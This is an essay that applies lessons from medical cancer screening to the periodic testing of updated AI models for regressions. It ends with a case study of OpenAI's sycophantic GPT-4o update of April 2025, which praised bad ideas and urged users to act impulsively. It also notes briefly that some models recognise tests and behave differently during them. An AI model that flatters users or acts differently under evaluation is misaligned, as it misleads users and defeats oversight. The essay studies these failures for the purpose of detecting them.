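# Periodic Screening of Updated AI Models for Behavioural Regression

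## What screening is, and how it applies to a model that keeps changing

Screening means testing people who seem well, to find disease before it leads them to see a doctor. American public health agencies built large screening programmes in the 1950s, and doctors have argued ever since over when screening helps and when it does harm. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem because they keep changing after release. Developers train them further, rewrite their instructions and replace the software that runs them, and any of these changes can unintentionally make a model less capable or less safe. This is called behavioural regression. Anyone who wants to catch regressions early has to decide what to test for, how often to test, and how many false alarms to accept, and medicine has more than half a century of experience with those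 questions.

### How a model changes after release

For screening, an update is any change to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), instructions, settings, filters or serving software that can alter what users receive. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to ChatGPT, includes dated examples of most of these kinds.

New training changes a model most deeply. After training a model on a huge body of text, developers put it through post-training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers and then a scoring system rewards some of its own answers over others. GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, went through five major updates of this sort in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update often combined many small adjustments that the company had tested one at a time, so the combination itself was new. Cursor, which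 makes a code editor, retrains a coding model on the reactions of its live users and has a new version ready as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, periodically rewrites the prompts of its apps, but the changes do not apply to the API, through which other companies' programs call the model. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, while chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. A person chatting with Claude and a business calling the same model are therefore using somewhat different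 products, so testing one does not fully test the other.

A model's settings can change by accident. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its "Standard" and "Light" levels, because users preferred faster replies. The same update lowered the "Extended" level by mistake, so users who had chosen it for deeper reasoning got less until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later.

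Changes to the software around a model can also affect the answers users get. Some services offer several models under one name and use a router to choose among them. In October 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a newly updated GPT-5 Instant, having previously sent them to slower reasoning models. Anthropic's Fable 5 has a classifier that checks for potentially dangerous requests about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests it flags go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Retuning the classifier changes which users get which model, even if neither model has changed. Serving software spreads the model's computation over many chips and picks each next word from the probabilities the model produces. A fault in this software can spoil answers even when the weights, prompt and settings are unchanged.

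Customers do not always know that a model has changed. They may call a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, a name that stays the same while the version behind it changes. For instance, the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" got a new snapshot in March 2025. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) treats silent changes as a supply-chain problem, in which a business depends on a part that its supplier swaps without notice. Announcements do not necessarily help much either. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that they tended to prefer its new version of GPT-4o, but admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

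### Tests after an update, tests by the calendar, and complaints

The most obvious time to test a model is right after it changes. Cursor runs each new version of its coding model through a set of evaluations and releases it only if no significant regression appears. For regulated industries, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases that runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major changes to the documents themselves. Each run is checked against earlier results for new factual errors, weakened refusals, leaks of sensitive material and similar problems, while differences in wording alone are ignored.

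A test can also run on a schedule, such as every week, whether or not anyone knows of a change. An outside customer of a silently updated service has little choice but to test this way, since an unannounced update can't trigger a test. The developer also has reason to do so, because a check limited to what an update is supposed to alter can miss side effects such as the Extended setting.

Screening is different from investigating complaints. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, Wilson and Jungner (1968) distinguished people who come for screening, who are "presumptively well", from patients, who come with a complaint. Testing a model after an update or on a regular schedule is screening in this sense. The distinction affects what a result means, because a complaint is already evidence that something is wrong and shows the investigator where to look, while a screening test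 starts without either. Complaints are still needed alongside screening. Wilson and Jungner warned that a screening examination is no "clean bill of health" and that people should still report symptoms as soon as they occur.

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This is a borderline case of screening, because the monitoring ran continuously and did not use a set of test questions. It still counts as screening because it did not depend on anyone reporting a fault. Returning users to the previous version in this way is called a rollback.

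A first test can be quite crude. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a measure of drift between one version of a system and the next:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{number of stored requests whose kind of outcome changes}}{\text{number of stored requests}}$$

The kind of outcome may be an answer, a refusal, a hand-over to a human or permission for an action. If 30 out of 1,000 stored requests change from one kind to another, the drift is 3%. Drift alone does not show failure, since some of the 30 changes may be improvements, but the developer knows which requests to inspect. The measure does not detect a correct answer that becomes a wrong one, because both are answers, so the developer must also test for correctness. *RADE* also calls for two sets of requests at every update, a permanent one for comparison over time and a fresh one for situations the old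 requests do not cover.

Medical screening divides the work in the same way. Wilson and Jungner adopted a definition from a 1951 American conference, in which a screening test quickly sorts people who probably have a disease from people who probably do not. Doctors make the diagnosis later, using a slower and better examination. For models, that second examination is the confirmatory test, which a developer gives only to updates that the first test has flagged.

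### Ten principles from 1968

Max Wilson was a medical officer at the Ministry of Health in London, and Gunnar Jungner ran a hospital chemistry department in Gothenburg. The World Health Organization commissioned their book at a time of enthusiasm for mass check-ups, and its lasting part is a list of ten conditions for a screening programme. In plain words:

1. The condition is an important health problem.
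2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a hidden or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People are willing to take the test.
7. Doctors understand how the condition develops, from the hidden stage to open illness.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases, with the diagnosis and treatment that follow, is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole.
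10. The search for cases continues over time and is not a single campaign.

A disease can be "important" without being common. Wilson and Jungner gave the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that is extremely rare but has very serious consequences unless doctors find and treat it early in life. They thought being able to treat the disease was perhaps the most important criterion for screening. Telling people they have a disease harms them if earlier treatment would not help.

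They also saw that the principle about how a disease develops can be hard to satisfy. To learn whether early treatment works, researchers must compare treated with untreated patients. Once doctors routinely treat every early case, withholding treatment looks unethical, so the trial never takes place and belief in the treatment passes "into the realm of folklore". Similarly, a developer that blocks every update its tests flag may never find out which of those updates would have been harmless.

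Wilson and Jungner's list is highly regarded, but it organises the working judgement of their field rather than the results of an experiment. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traced it back to ten criteria from the 1951 conference, in print by 1955, eight of which resemble the later principles. About a third of their book reproduces earlier publications, and they said they used the word "principles" for convenience rather than from dogma.

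### From the test to the whole programme

Fifty years later, Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, asked whether the ten principles were still the right ones. They searched English-language publications from 1968 to September 2015 and found 41 sets of screening principles, including the original. The sets ranged from 5 to 23 principles and together contained 367 distinct ones. The researchers reduced these to 12, then asked screening experts to rate the importance and clarity of each. Of 56 experts invited, 18 took part in a first round and 12 of those in a second. None could name a missing principle.

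The 12 principles fall into three domains. Three concern the disease: how much it matters, how it develops, and which people to test for it. Three concern the test, which should be accurate, give results that are interpretable using agreed cut-off points, and lead to an agreed course of action. The remaining six concern the programme as a whole. It needs staff and equipment, coordination with the rest of the health system, ethical acceptability, benefits that outweigh its harms, an economic evaluation, and continuous quality control.

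The thinking has moved towards that last domain. Three of the ten principles of 1968 were about the programme, compared with six of the 12 in the new list and 46% of all the individual principles that the review collected. The additions with no counterpart in 1968 include weighing benefits against harms and managing quality. Much of this shift came from experience, which showed that an accurate test does not help a patient whose result is lost or who waits a year for treatment. Sturdy, Miller and colleagues (2020) brought together screening experts from nine countries and, in *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner*, report wide agreement that organised programmes do better than tests that doctors offer ad hoc. They also quote three British specialists, who wrote that "all screening programmes do harm" and that some "do good as well".

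The 12 principles are not proven rules. Dobrow and colleagues did not assess the quality of the publications they gathered, and a principle can appear in many publications without evidence that programmes following it save more lives. They acknowledge that the evidence on programmes is less developed than the evidence on diseases and tests, and that journals may prefer papers that revise the old list to papers that endorse it.

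Still, the shift carries over to models easily. An excellent set of tests achieves little if the engineer who sees the flag has no authority to stop the release, or if nobody has kept the previous version ready to run. Chishti's proposal for companies that build on hosted models already looks more like a programme than a test. It combines written rules for what the model may do, tests grouped by type of risk, and gates that block an update until it meets set standards. In an exploratory trial on several model versions, Chishti found that tests aimed at particular risks could uncover regressions that overall scores missed. The evidence is early, but it bears on what to test, because an overall average can hold steady while one ability that a customer depends on gets worse.

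### What a flag is worth

Four quantities describe how far to trust a test. Sensitivity is the share of real regressions that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless updates that it correctly passes. The base rate is the share of updates that contain a real regression, before anyone runs a test. Together they determine the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged updates that really contain a regression:

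$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The numerator is the real regressions that the test catches. The denominator adds the false alarms, the flags on updates that contain no regression.

Suppose that 5% of updates contain a regression, and that a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 2,000 updates, 100 contain a regression, and the test catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 harmless updates, which makes 95 false alarms. Only 80 of the 175 flags, or about 46%, are correct, even though the test passes 95% of harmless updates, because harmless updates far outnumber those with a regression. A pass is more reliable, since only 20 of the 1,825 updates that pass, or 1.1%, contain a regression.

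These figures are illustrative, and the base rate matters most. With the same test, only 14% of flags are real regressions at a base rate of 1%, compared with 80% at a base rate of 20%. A developer can hardly know its base rate exactly, since it counts only the regressions that some test or complaint has revealed. More frequent updates also produce more false alarms. At 95% specificity, a developer that made five harmless updates a year would see a false alarm about once in four years, whereas one that produced a harmless version every five hours would see one or two a week.

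Medicine has two standard ways to get more out of an imperfect test. One is to test people who are more likely to have the disease. AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter of a Canadian public health textbook, notes that breast cancer programmes invite women from 50 to 75, though men and younger women also get the disease. A developer could likewise test most thoroughly after the kinds of change that have most often gone wrong before. The other is to check positive results with a confirmatory test. If the 175 flagged updates in the example went through a second test as good as the first, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 69 flags would remain and 93% of them would be real. But the second test would miss 16 real regressions, so the two tests together would miss 36 out of 100 instead of 20. Two tests that share the same questions also probably would not make their mistakes independently.

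When a test produces a score, moving the cutoff to improve sensitivity reduces specificity, and vice versa. Wilson and Jungner illustrated this with anaemia, which shows as a low level of haemoglobin in the blood. In their example of 100 people, 20 of them anaemic, a cutoff of 12 grams per 100 millilitres identifies 19 of the 20 but wrongly flags 10 healthy people. Lowering the cutoff to 10 grams reduces the false alarms to two but identifies only 15 of the anaemic people.

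They also point out that some diseases, such as phenylketonuria, divide people into two groups, ill and well, even if the groups' scores overlap. Blood pressure does not seem to work that way. Most people are near the middle, some are higher, and "high blood pressure" begins wherever doctors put the line. Strictly speaking, sensitivity and specificity then have no meaning, because everyone above the line is ill by definition. They are still useful in practice because the measurement is indirect and unsteady. Much of what people care about in a model, such as how readily it flatters or how often it refuses a reasonable request, looks more like blood pressure than like phenylketonuria. A developer has to decide how much of such a behaviour counts as a regression before anyone can say how well a test detects one.

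### What corresponds to what

| In medicine | For a model that keeps changing |
|---|---|
| The person who comes for screening | One update, compared with the version before it |
| The disease | A behavioural regression |
| The hidden stage | The time before the regression does noticeable harm or users report it |
| The screening test | A quick, usually automatic comparison of the two versions |
| The diagnosis | A confirmatory test, often with human judges |
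| The treatment | A fix or a rollback |
| The harm of treatment | Delay to a good update, or a return to a worse model |

Rollback seems better than most medical treatments because it can restore the earlier state, but it also removes whatever the update improved. When OpenAI rolled back the o4-mini snapshot, users lost the intended improvement in answer length along with the fault. Rollback can also take time. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, the company took around 24 hours to complete the rollback, partly to avoid causing new problems. A fix, such as a hasty rewrite of the system prompt, is also an update and can introduce its own regression. Users face these drawbacks for no benefit if the flag was a false alarm, or if it was an overdiagnosis, in which the test finds a real abnormality that would never have caused harm.

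A developer can test an update before any user meets it, and can lengthen the hidden stage by delaying the release, whereas a disease is already in the patient when screening starts. But a missed regression reaches everyone who uses the new version, so it can harm far more people than a missed tumour. Wilson and Jungner were willing to accept a fairly high rate of false positives in return for very few missed cases, partly because a missed case of infectious disease spreads. The same reasoning applies to a faulty update, because its harm is not limited to one person.

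The comparison with medical screening is weakest on what counts as a disease. Doctors and patients mostly agree that a tumour is bad, but people who use the same model want different things from it. When OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, it considered the cut at the Extended level a regression because that cut was unintended. It made the cut at the Standard level deliberately, and had evidence that users liked faster replies. A customer who relied on Standard for difficult work might have measured the same kind of decline at both levels, and would have had good reason to call both cuts regressions.

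## Cancer screening that found more disease and saved no lives

A screening programme can find many cases of a disease early without reducing deaths from it. Researchers have studied this most closely in neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue that mainly affects young children. Japan tested most of its infants for it until 2003. South Korea had a similar experience with thyroid cancer in adults. The early figures in both countries looked like success, and a developer that checks its models for regressions could misread its own figures in the same ways.

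### Testing infants for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma seemed to meet most of Wilson and Jungner's conditions for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors cure about 90% of children whose disease appears before 18 months of age. Only about 55% of children diagnosed between the ages of one and four survive for five years, according to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*. Most of these tumours also release two substances into the urine, so a test is cheap and needs no needle.

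*MYCN gene amplification is a powerful prognostic factor even in infantile neuroblastoma* describes the Japanese procedure. Health centres gave parents a kit at the child's three-month check-up, and the parents later collected urine at home and posted it to a laboratory. If the level of either substance was more than 2.5 standard deviations above normal for the child's age, a hospital examined the child. Between April 1987 and March 2000, 14.5 million infants took the test, 85% of those eligible. Doctors diagnosed neuroblastoma in 2,084 of them, or about one in 7,000.

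Survival among Kyoto's neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after the city began screening in 1973 (Katanoda, 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*). In the first three years of Japan's national programme, screening found 337 infants with the disease, and 97% of them were alive in 1990. But these figures cover only children with a diagnosis, so they do not show whether fewer Japanese children were dying of neuroblastoma.

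Two studies outside Japan addressed that question. *Screening for neuroblastoma is ineffective...* (Woods, Tuchman and colleagues) compared children born in Quebec over five years with children in places that did not screen, such as Ontario. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) describes a German study that offered the test in six of the 16 states and used the other ten for comparison. The German researchers tested at one year partly because six months might be too early to catch the dangerous tumours.

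| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children offered the test | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Children tested | 425,816 at 3 weeks, 349,706 at 6 months | 1,475,773 |
| Cases that screening found | 43 | 149 |
| Cases that appeared after a normal test | 52 | 55 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.11 times the rate in Ontario | 1.3 per 100,000 screened children, 1.2 per 100,000 in the other states |

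Quebec had 118 cases, whereas the researchers would have expected 54.5 without screening. The extra cases were in infants under one. Advanced disease did not become rarer in older children, although early treatment should have prevented it. In Germany, the rate of advanced disease was nearly the same with screening (3.7 cases per 100,000 children) as without it (3.8).

The Quebec study alone could not rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for its death rate, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.64 to 1.92 times Ontario's rate, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*. The larger German study makes a benefit much less likely. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) gives its final results after at least ten years of follow-up. There were 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in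 the screening states and 3.8 elsewhere, a difference easily explained by chance. Neither study assigned children to screening at random, so the regions might have differed in other ways, but the two studies reached the same result in different countries and with children screened at different ages.

Woods, who led the Quebec study, explains why early detection did not help. Most of the tumours that screening found would have disappeared without treatment, or doctors could have cured them later with surgery and mild chemotherapy. The deadly tumours often did not release the substances that the test detects, grew too fast for a test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small.

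Treating cancers found by screening did harm. Hanai, Abe and colleagues (2005), in *Results of Neuroblastoma Screening in Sapporo*, report that the city's test at six months of age found 77 infants with neuroblastoma. All 77 had surgery, and one infant died of complications.

### Why Japan stopped

The Quebec and German death rates appeared in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002. Japan's health ministry set up a committee in May 2003, and three months later the committee recommended suspending the programme.

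Some Japanese evidence suggested that screening did save lives. In one government-funded study, screened children were 72% less likely to die of neuroblastoma than unscreened children. But only about 10% of the children in the study were unscreened, and they may have been less healthy to begin with. AFMC notes that people who accept screening tend to be healthier than people who do not. The researchers planned to check whether the unscreened children also died more often of other causes, which screening could not have prevented, but the ministry did not give them access to the death certificates.

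Stopping the programme was a further test of whether it had worked. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months of Age*, by Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), reported that diagnoses among infants under one in Osaka fell from 139 per million a year in 2000–2004 to 28 in 2005–2009. The death rate among all children under 15 was 2.7 per million in both periods. Survival was improving throughout these decades, so better treatment might have hidden a small rise in deaths from ending screening. *Incidence of stage IV neuroblastoma patients 2-5 years of age was increased*, a conference abstract by Yoneda, Tajiri and colleagues (2016), reported more cases of the most advanced disease among children aged two to five after screening ended. But a later national analysis, described by the National Cancer Institute, followed deaths up to 2014 and found no substantial change.

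### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid became common at the same time. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, as Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014). The death rate stayed the same. Most of the additional tumours were very small. Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016) puts the yearly economic burden of the disease at $257 million in 2000 and $1.7 billion in 2010.

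Small thyroid tumours are common in people who never fall ill from them. Autopsies have found them in about 10% of adults who died without knowing they had one, according to *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer*. Screening with a sensitive scanner can therefore lead to cancer diagnoses in many healthy people. Most patients who have surgery must take replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, 11% suffered damage to the glands that control blood calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord, according to an analysis quoted in *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014).

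Diagnoses could also rise while deaths stayed level if real disease increased and treatment improved. Comparing income groups helps tell the explanations apart. In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, richer Koreans had more screening, more diagnoses and more surgical complications, while poorer Koreans had more deaths. For lung cancer and stroke, the study's comparison conditions, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. Thyroid diagnoses therefore seem to have followed access to scans more closely than the amount of dangerous disease.

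The same study found that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015, with no matching change in deaths. Three years is a short time, though, to see the fall affect deaths from a slow-growing cancer. Many researchers credit the public debate about overdiagnosis with starting the fall, but *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* points out that diagnoses began to fall in 2012–2013, and overdiagnosis remained a minor issue in Korea until 2014.

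A later study, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, reported that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, which seemed to show that the retreat from screening had led to more deaths. But Jung, Park and Kang (2025) replied in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* that the study had counted deaths among thyroid cancer patients, not in the whole population. If 300 of 40,000 patients die each year, the death rate is 0.75%. If doctors then stop diagnosing 20,000 harmless tumours, the same 300 deaths among the remaining 20,000 patients double the rate to 1.5%. A rising death rate among patients therefore cannot show that doctors missed dangerous tumours, although they may have missed some.

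### Lead-time bias

Screening can also raise survival figures without extending anyone's life, because survival is measured from diagnosis. This is called lead-time bias. Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. Without screening, he notices symptoms at 67 and survives for three years after diagnosis. With screening, his doctors find the cancer at 63 and he survives for seven. He now counts as a five-year survivor, even though screening did not delay his death.

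Lead-time bias affected the early Japanese results. New South Wales, in Australia, planned its own neuroblastoma screening programme in the 1980s based on those results. The state dropped its plan after an Australian specialist recalculated survival from each child's date of birth instead of the date of diagnosis and found that the difference between screened and unscreened children disappeared.

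A developer can make the same mistake by reporting how long before users complained its tests flagged a fault. Suppose an update on 1 March makes a model worse, users begin to complain on 15 March, and the developer rolls the update back on 20 March. With a weekly test, the developer might get a flag on 4 March, spend two weeks debating whether the fault is real, and still roll back on 20 March. The test gave 11 days of warning, but users had the worse model for 19 days with or without it. The developer can judge whether screening helped by the time from release to rollback, but not by the length of the warning.

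### Length bias

A periodic test is more likely to catch a disease that stays detectable for a long time. Suppose 100 people develop a slow tumour that a test can detect for two years before symptoms appear, and 100 develop a fast one that it can detect for only three months. A yearly test will find all 100 slow tumours but only about 25 of the fast ones. If 90% of people with slow tumours and 20% of people with fast tumours survive, with or without screening, then 95 of the 125 people found by screening survive (76%), compared with 20% of the other 75. Screening seems to improve survival, but the gap exists only because the test finds a larger share of the slow tumours.

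The German results were similarly split. Screening found cancer in 149 children, three of whom died. In another 55, cancer appeared after a normal test, and 14 of them died. Survival in the first group alone was 98%, although the programme did not reduce deaths.

For a model, suppose that faults begin at random times and that a check always recognises a fault that is present. The chance of catching a fault is then

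$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{duration of the fault}}{\text{screening interval}}\right)$$

A weekly check would catch all of 100 faults that each lasted two weeks, but only about 14 of 100 that each lasted a day. The developer would then study about seven two-week faults for every one-day fault, even though both kinds were equally common.

In cancer, fast-growing tumours are usually the dangerous ones. Brief faults in a model are not always worse than lasting ones, but some are likely to be serious, because a fault that ruins many answers provokes complaints within hours and the developer removes it before the next scheduled check. A slight decline that nobody reports can last for months. Scheduled checks will therefore tend to find mild faults, and a developer that relies on those checks will underestimate how severe its regressions are.

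### Overdiagnosis and false alarms

Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening had overdiagnosed about 7 children in every 100,000. That is about 100 of the 149 cases that screening found among the 1.48 million children tested, with an uncertainty range of about 70 to 135. The overdiagnosed children did have neuroblastoma, and the laboratories had made no mistakes, but it was wrong to assume that their tumours would have harmed them.

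The same can happen with a model. Suppose an update slightly lowers its accuracy on trivia that its users never ask about. The developer repeats the test, confirms the decline, and holds back the update for a week of further training. The developer records this as another regression caught, but users wait longer for the improvements, and the extra training may damage something else.

A count of regressions caught therefore doesn't measure how much harm the checks prevented. A developer that doubles the number of its tests will probably find more declines even if its updates are no worse than before, just as Korean doctors found more tumours when they scanned more necks. To learn which declines matter, the developer has to leave some unfixed and find out what happens to users. Japanese doctors similarly watched selected small neuroblastomas instead of operating, and some disappeared.

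A false alarm is a different mistake, because the child has no tumour. Eating bananas or vanilla could raise the levels of substances that some versions of the urine test measured. Better laboratory methods correctly cleared about 99.9% of healthy children, but the disease was so rare that many of the children flagged were still healthy. In Quebec 52% of flagged children had neuroblastoma, but in Germany only 8.4% did, or about 11 healthy children for every sick one. Doctors often had to test the healthy children repeatedly over a long time before they could tell the parents there was no cancer.

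A confirmatory test can rule out some false alarms. If an automatic grader marks a new model down only because it formats its answers differently, human judges might find the answers as good as before. But a confirmatory test does not help with overdiagnosis, because the decline is real and a more accurate test will only confirm it.

### Cases that arise between tests

In Quebec, more cases appeared after a normal test than screening had found. Some of those tumours may have grown after the last test, and the test may have missed others.

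About 90% of children who came to doctors with symptoms of neuroblastoma had raised marker levels in their urine, so doctors had reason to expect a urine test to be about as sensitive in screening. Its measured sensitivity in screening was between 40% and 80%. Children who are already ill are a poor sample of children whose disease is still hidden. Similarly, if a developer builds a test from faults that users have already reported and then measures the test on those faults, the test will probably do worse on faults that nobody has seen yet.

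A model can pass every check on Monday and develop a fault on Tuesday because of a misconfigured server. A developer that counts only what its tests catch will have no record of this failure. It also needs to log regressions that users and staff discover, then rerun the last test on the version that was live when that test was first run, with the same settings and serving software where possible. If the fault was already present, the test needs better questions. If it began later, only more frequent checks or continuous monitoring would have caught it sooner.

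### A programme that prevented deaths

Bowel cancer screening shows that finding disease early can work. A British trial randomly divided about 170,000 people aged 55 to 64 into two groups and invited one of them for a single examination of the lower bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. After about 21 years, the invited group had roughly a quarter fewer cases of bowel cancer and a quarter fewer deaths from it than the other group, even though more than a quarter of those invited never attended.

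The examination worked because most bowel cancers grow over many years from polyps, small growths that a doctor can see and usually remove on the spot. Removing them prevents some cancers from starting, which is why the number of cases fell. Neuroblastoma screening, by contrast, roughly doubled the number of cases. Because people were divided at random, the researchers could compare deaths in the two whole groups, including people who never attended and people whose cancer the examination missed. Lead-time bias and length bias could not distort that comparison.

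A check before release is the closest equivalent for a model, because the developer can remove a fault before it harms anyone. To learn whether its checks help, a developer would likewise have to compare the harm users suffer with and without them, including harm from faults the checks missed.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Nobody knows the day a tumour began, but a developer has a record of when it changed its model. It can therefore test when the risk is greatest and measure every delay in detection from the update. This largely removes lead-time bias, at least for faults that an update caused. The record does not help with faults that start when a chip fails or traffic rises, and an outside customer may have no record of changes.

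An infant in Japan gave one small urine sample, but a developer can put the same question to a model a thousand times, and can often run the old and new versions side by side under identical conditions. This reduces false alarms from chance variation in the answers, though not those from a bad question or a biased grader. A developer can also run trials that would have been difficult in medicine, by randomly assigning users to the old or new version in an A/B test and measuring what happens to each group. Woods says a randomised study in Quebec would have been problematic because of overlap in who was screened, so he and his colleagues had to compare whole regions.

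Unlike a surgeon who has removed a thyroid, a developer that has rolled back an update can reverse the decision if the flag turns out to be wrong. A false alarm therefore does less harm than in medicine, so a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a surgeon should. This does not apply if the old version has a security hole or if customers have already rebuilt their products around the new one.

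The remaining difference makes AI models harder to screen than tumours. Some neuroblastomas escaped the urine test because they did not release the substances it measured, but tumours do not change their chemistry in response to being tested. Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Repeating the test does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises it once may recognise it every time. Even a thousand consistent answers would then mislead the developer about how the model behaves with users.

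## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

A faulty update can pass every test because none of the tests measures the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised bad ideas, fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, published on 2 May, describes what OpenAI had tested, what it had missed, and why it released the update despite doubts among its testers.

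### The checks before launch

OpenAI was using four kinds of check on a new version of the model:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt to use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
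| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide | Passed |
| Small A/B tests | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their choices between two answers, and how much they used the model | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. These evaluations dealt mostly with people who want a model's help doing harm, whereas a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results more to follow progress than to stop launches. Its most advanced models were also tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks. The offline evaluations, spot checks and A/B tests gave managers evidence to weigh, and OpenAI mentioned no score at which they had to stop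 an update.

### Why the model became more flattering

In post-training, several reward signals score GPT-4o's answers, and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

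A simplified example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose that the reward for an answer is

$$R = (1 - w) \times \text{primary score} + w \times \text{approval score}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' approval. A frank answer has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.6, and a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer earns the higher reward as long as $w$ is below 0.4. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.25, training still favours frankness, and the same is true of a second change of the same size. Together they raise $w$ to 0.5. The flattering answer now earns 0.75 and the frank one 0.70, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

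OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one by one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff who examined the update did reach a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

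Models can learn sycophancy from the example answers they are trained to imitate, as well as from rewards for approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. Excessive validation of the user jumped in every family at the imitation stage, which normally comes before any training on people's preferences. A developer that tested for sycophancy only after changing its rewards could therefore miss a regression caused by new example answers.

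### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the new version's intelligence and personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise (The Decoder, 2025). Users soon posted examples. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

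OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began the rollback, which took about a day. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. The tests before launch did not shorten that time, because OpenAI found the fault only through complaints and monitoring after launch.

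A milder form of the fault remained after the rollback. OpenAI restored a version from late March that employees called GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that compares each update only with the version before it will not notice a fault that both versions share. To see how far a behaviour has shifted over several updates, it also needs to compare each one with the same older version as a fixed baseline.

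It is hard to say how much harm the April version did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But their investigation covers months of use and several versions of the model, and some of these people might have become ill anyway.

### What the A/B test measured

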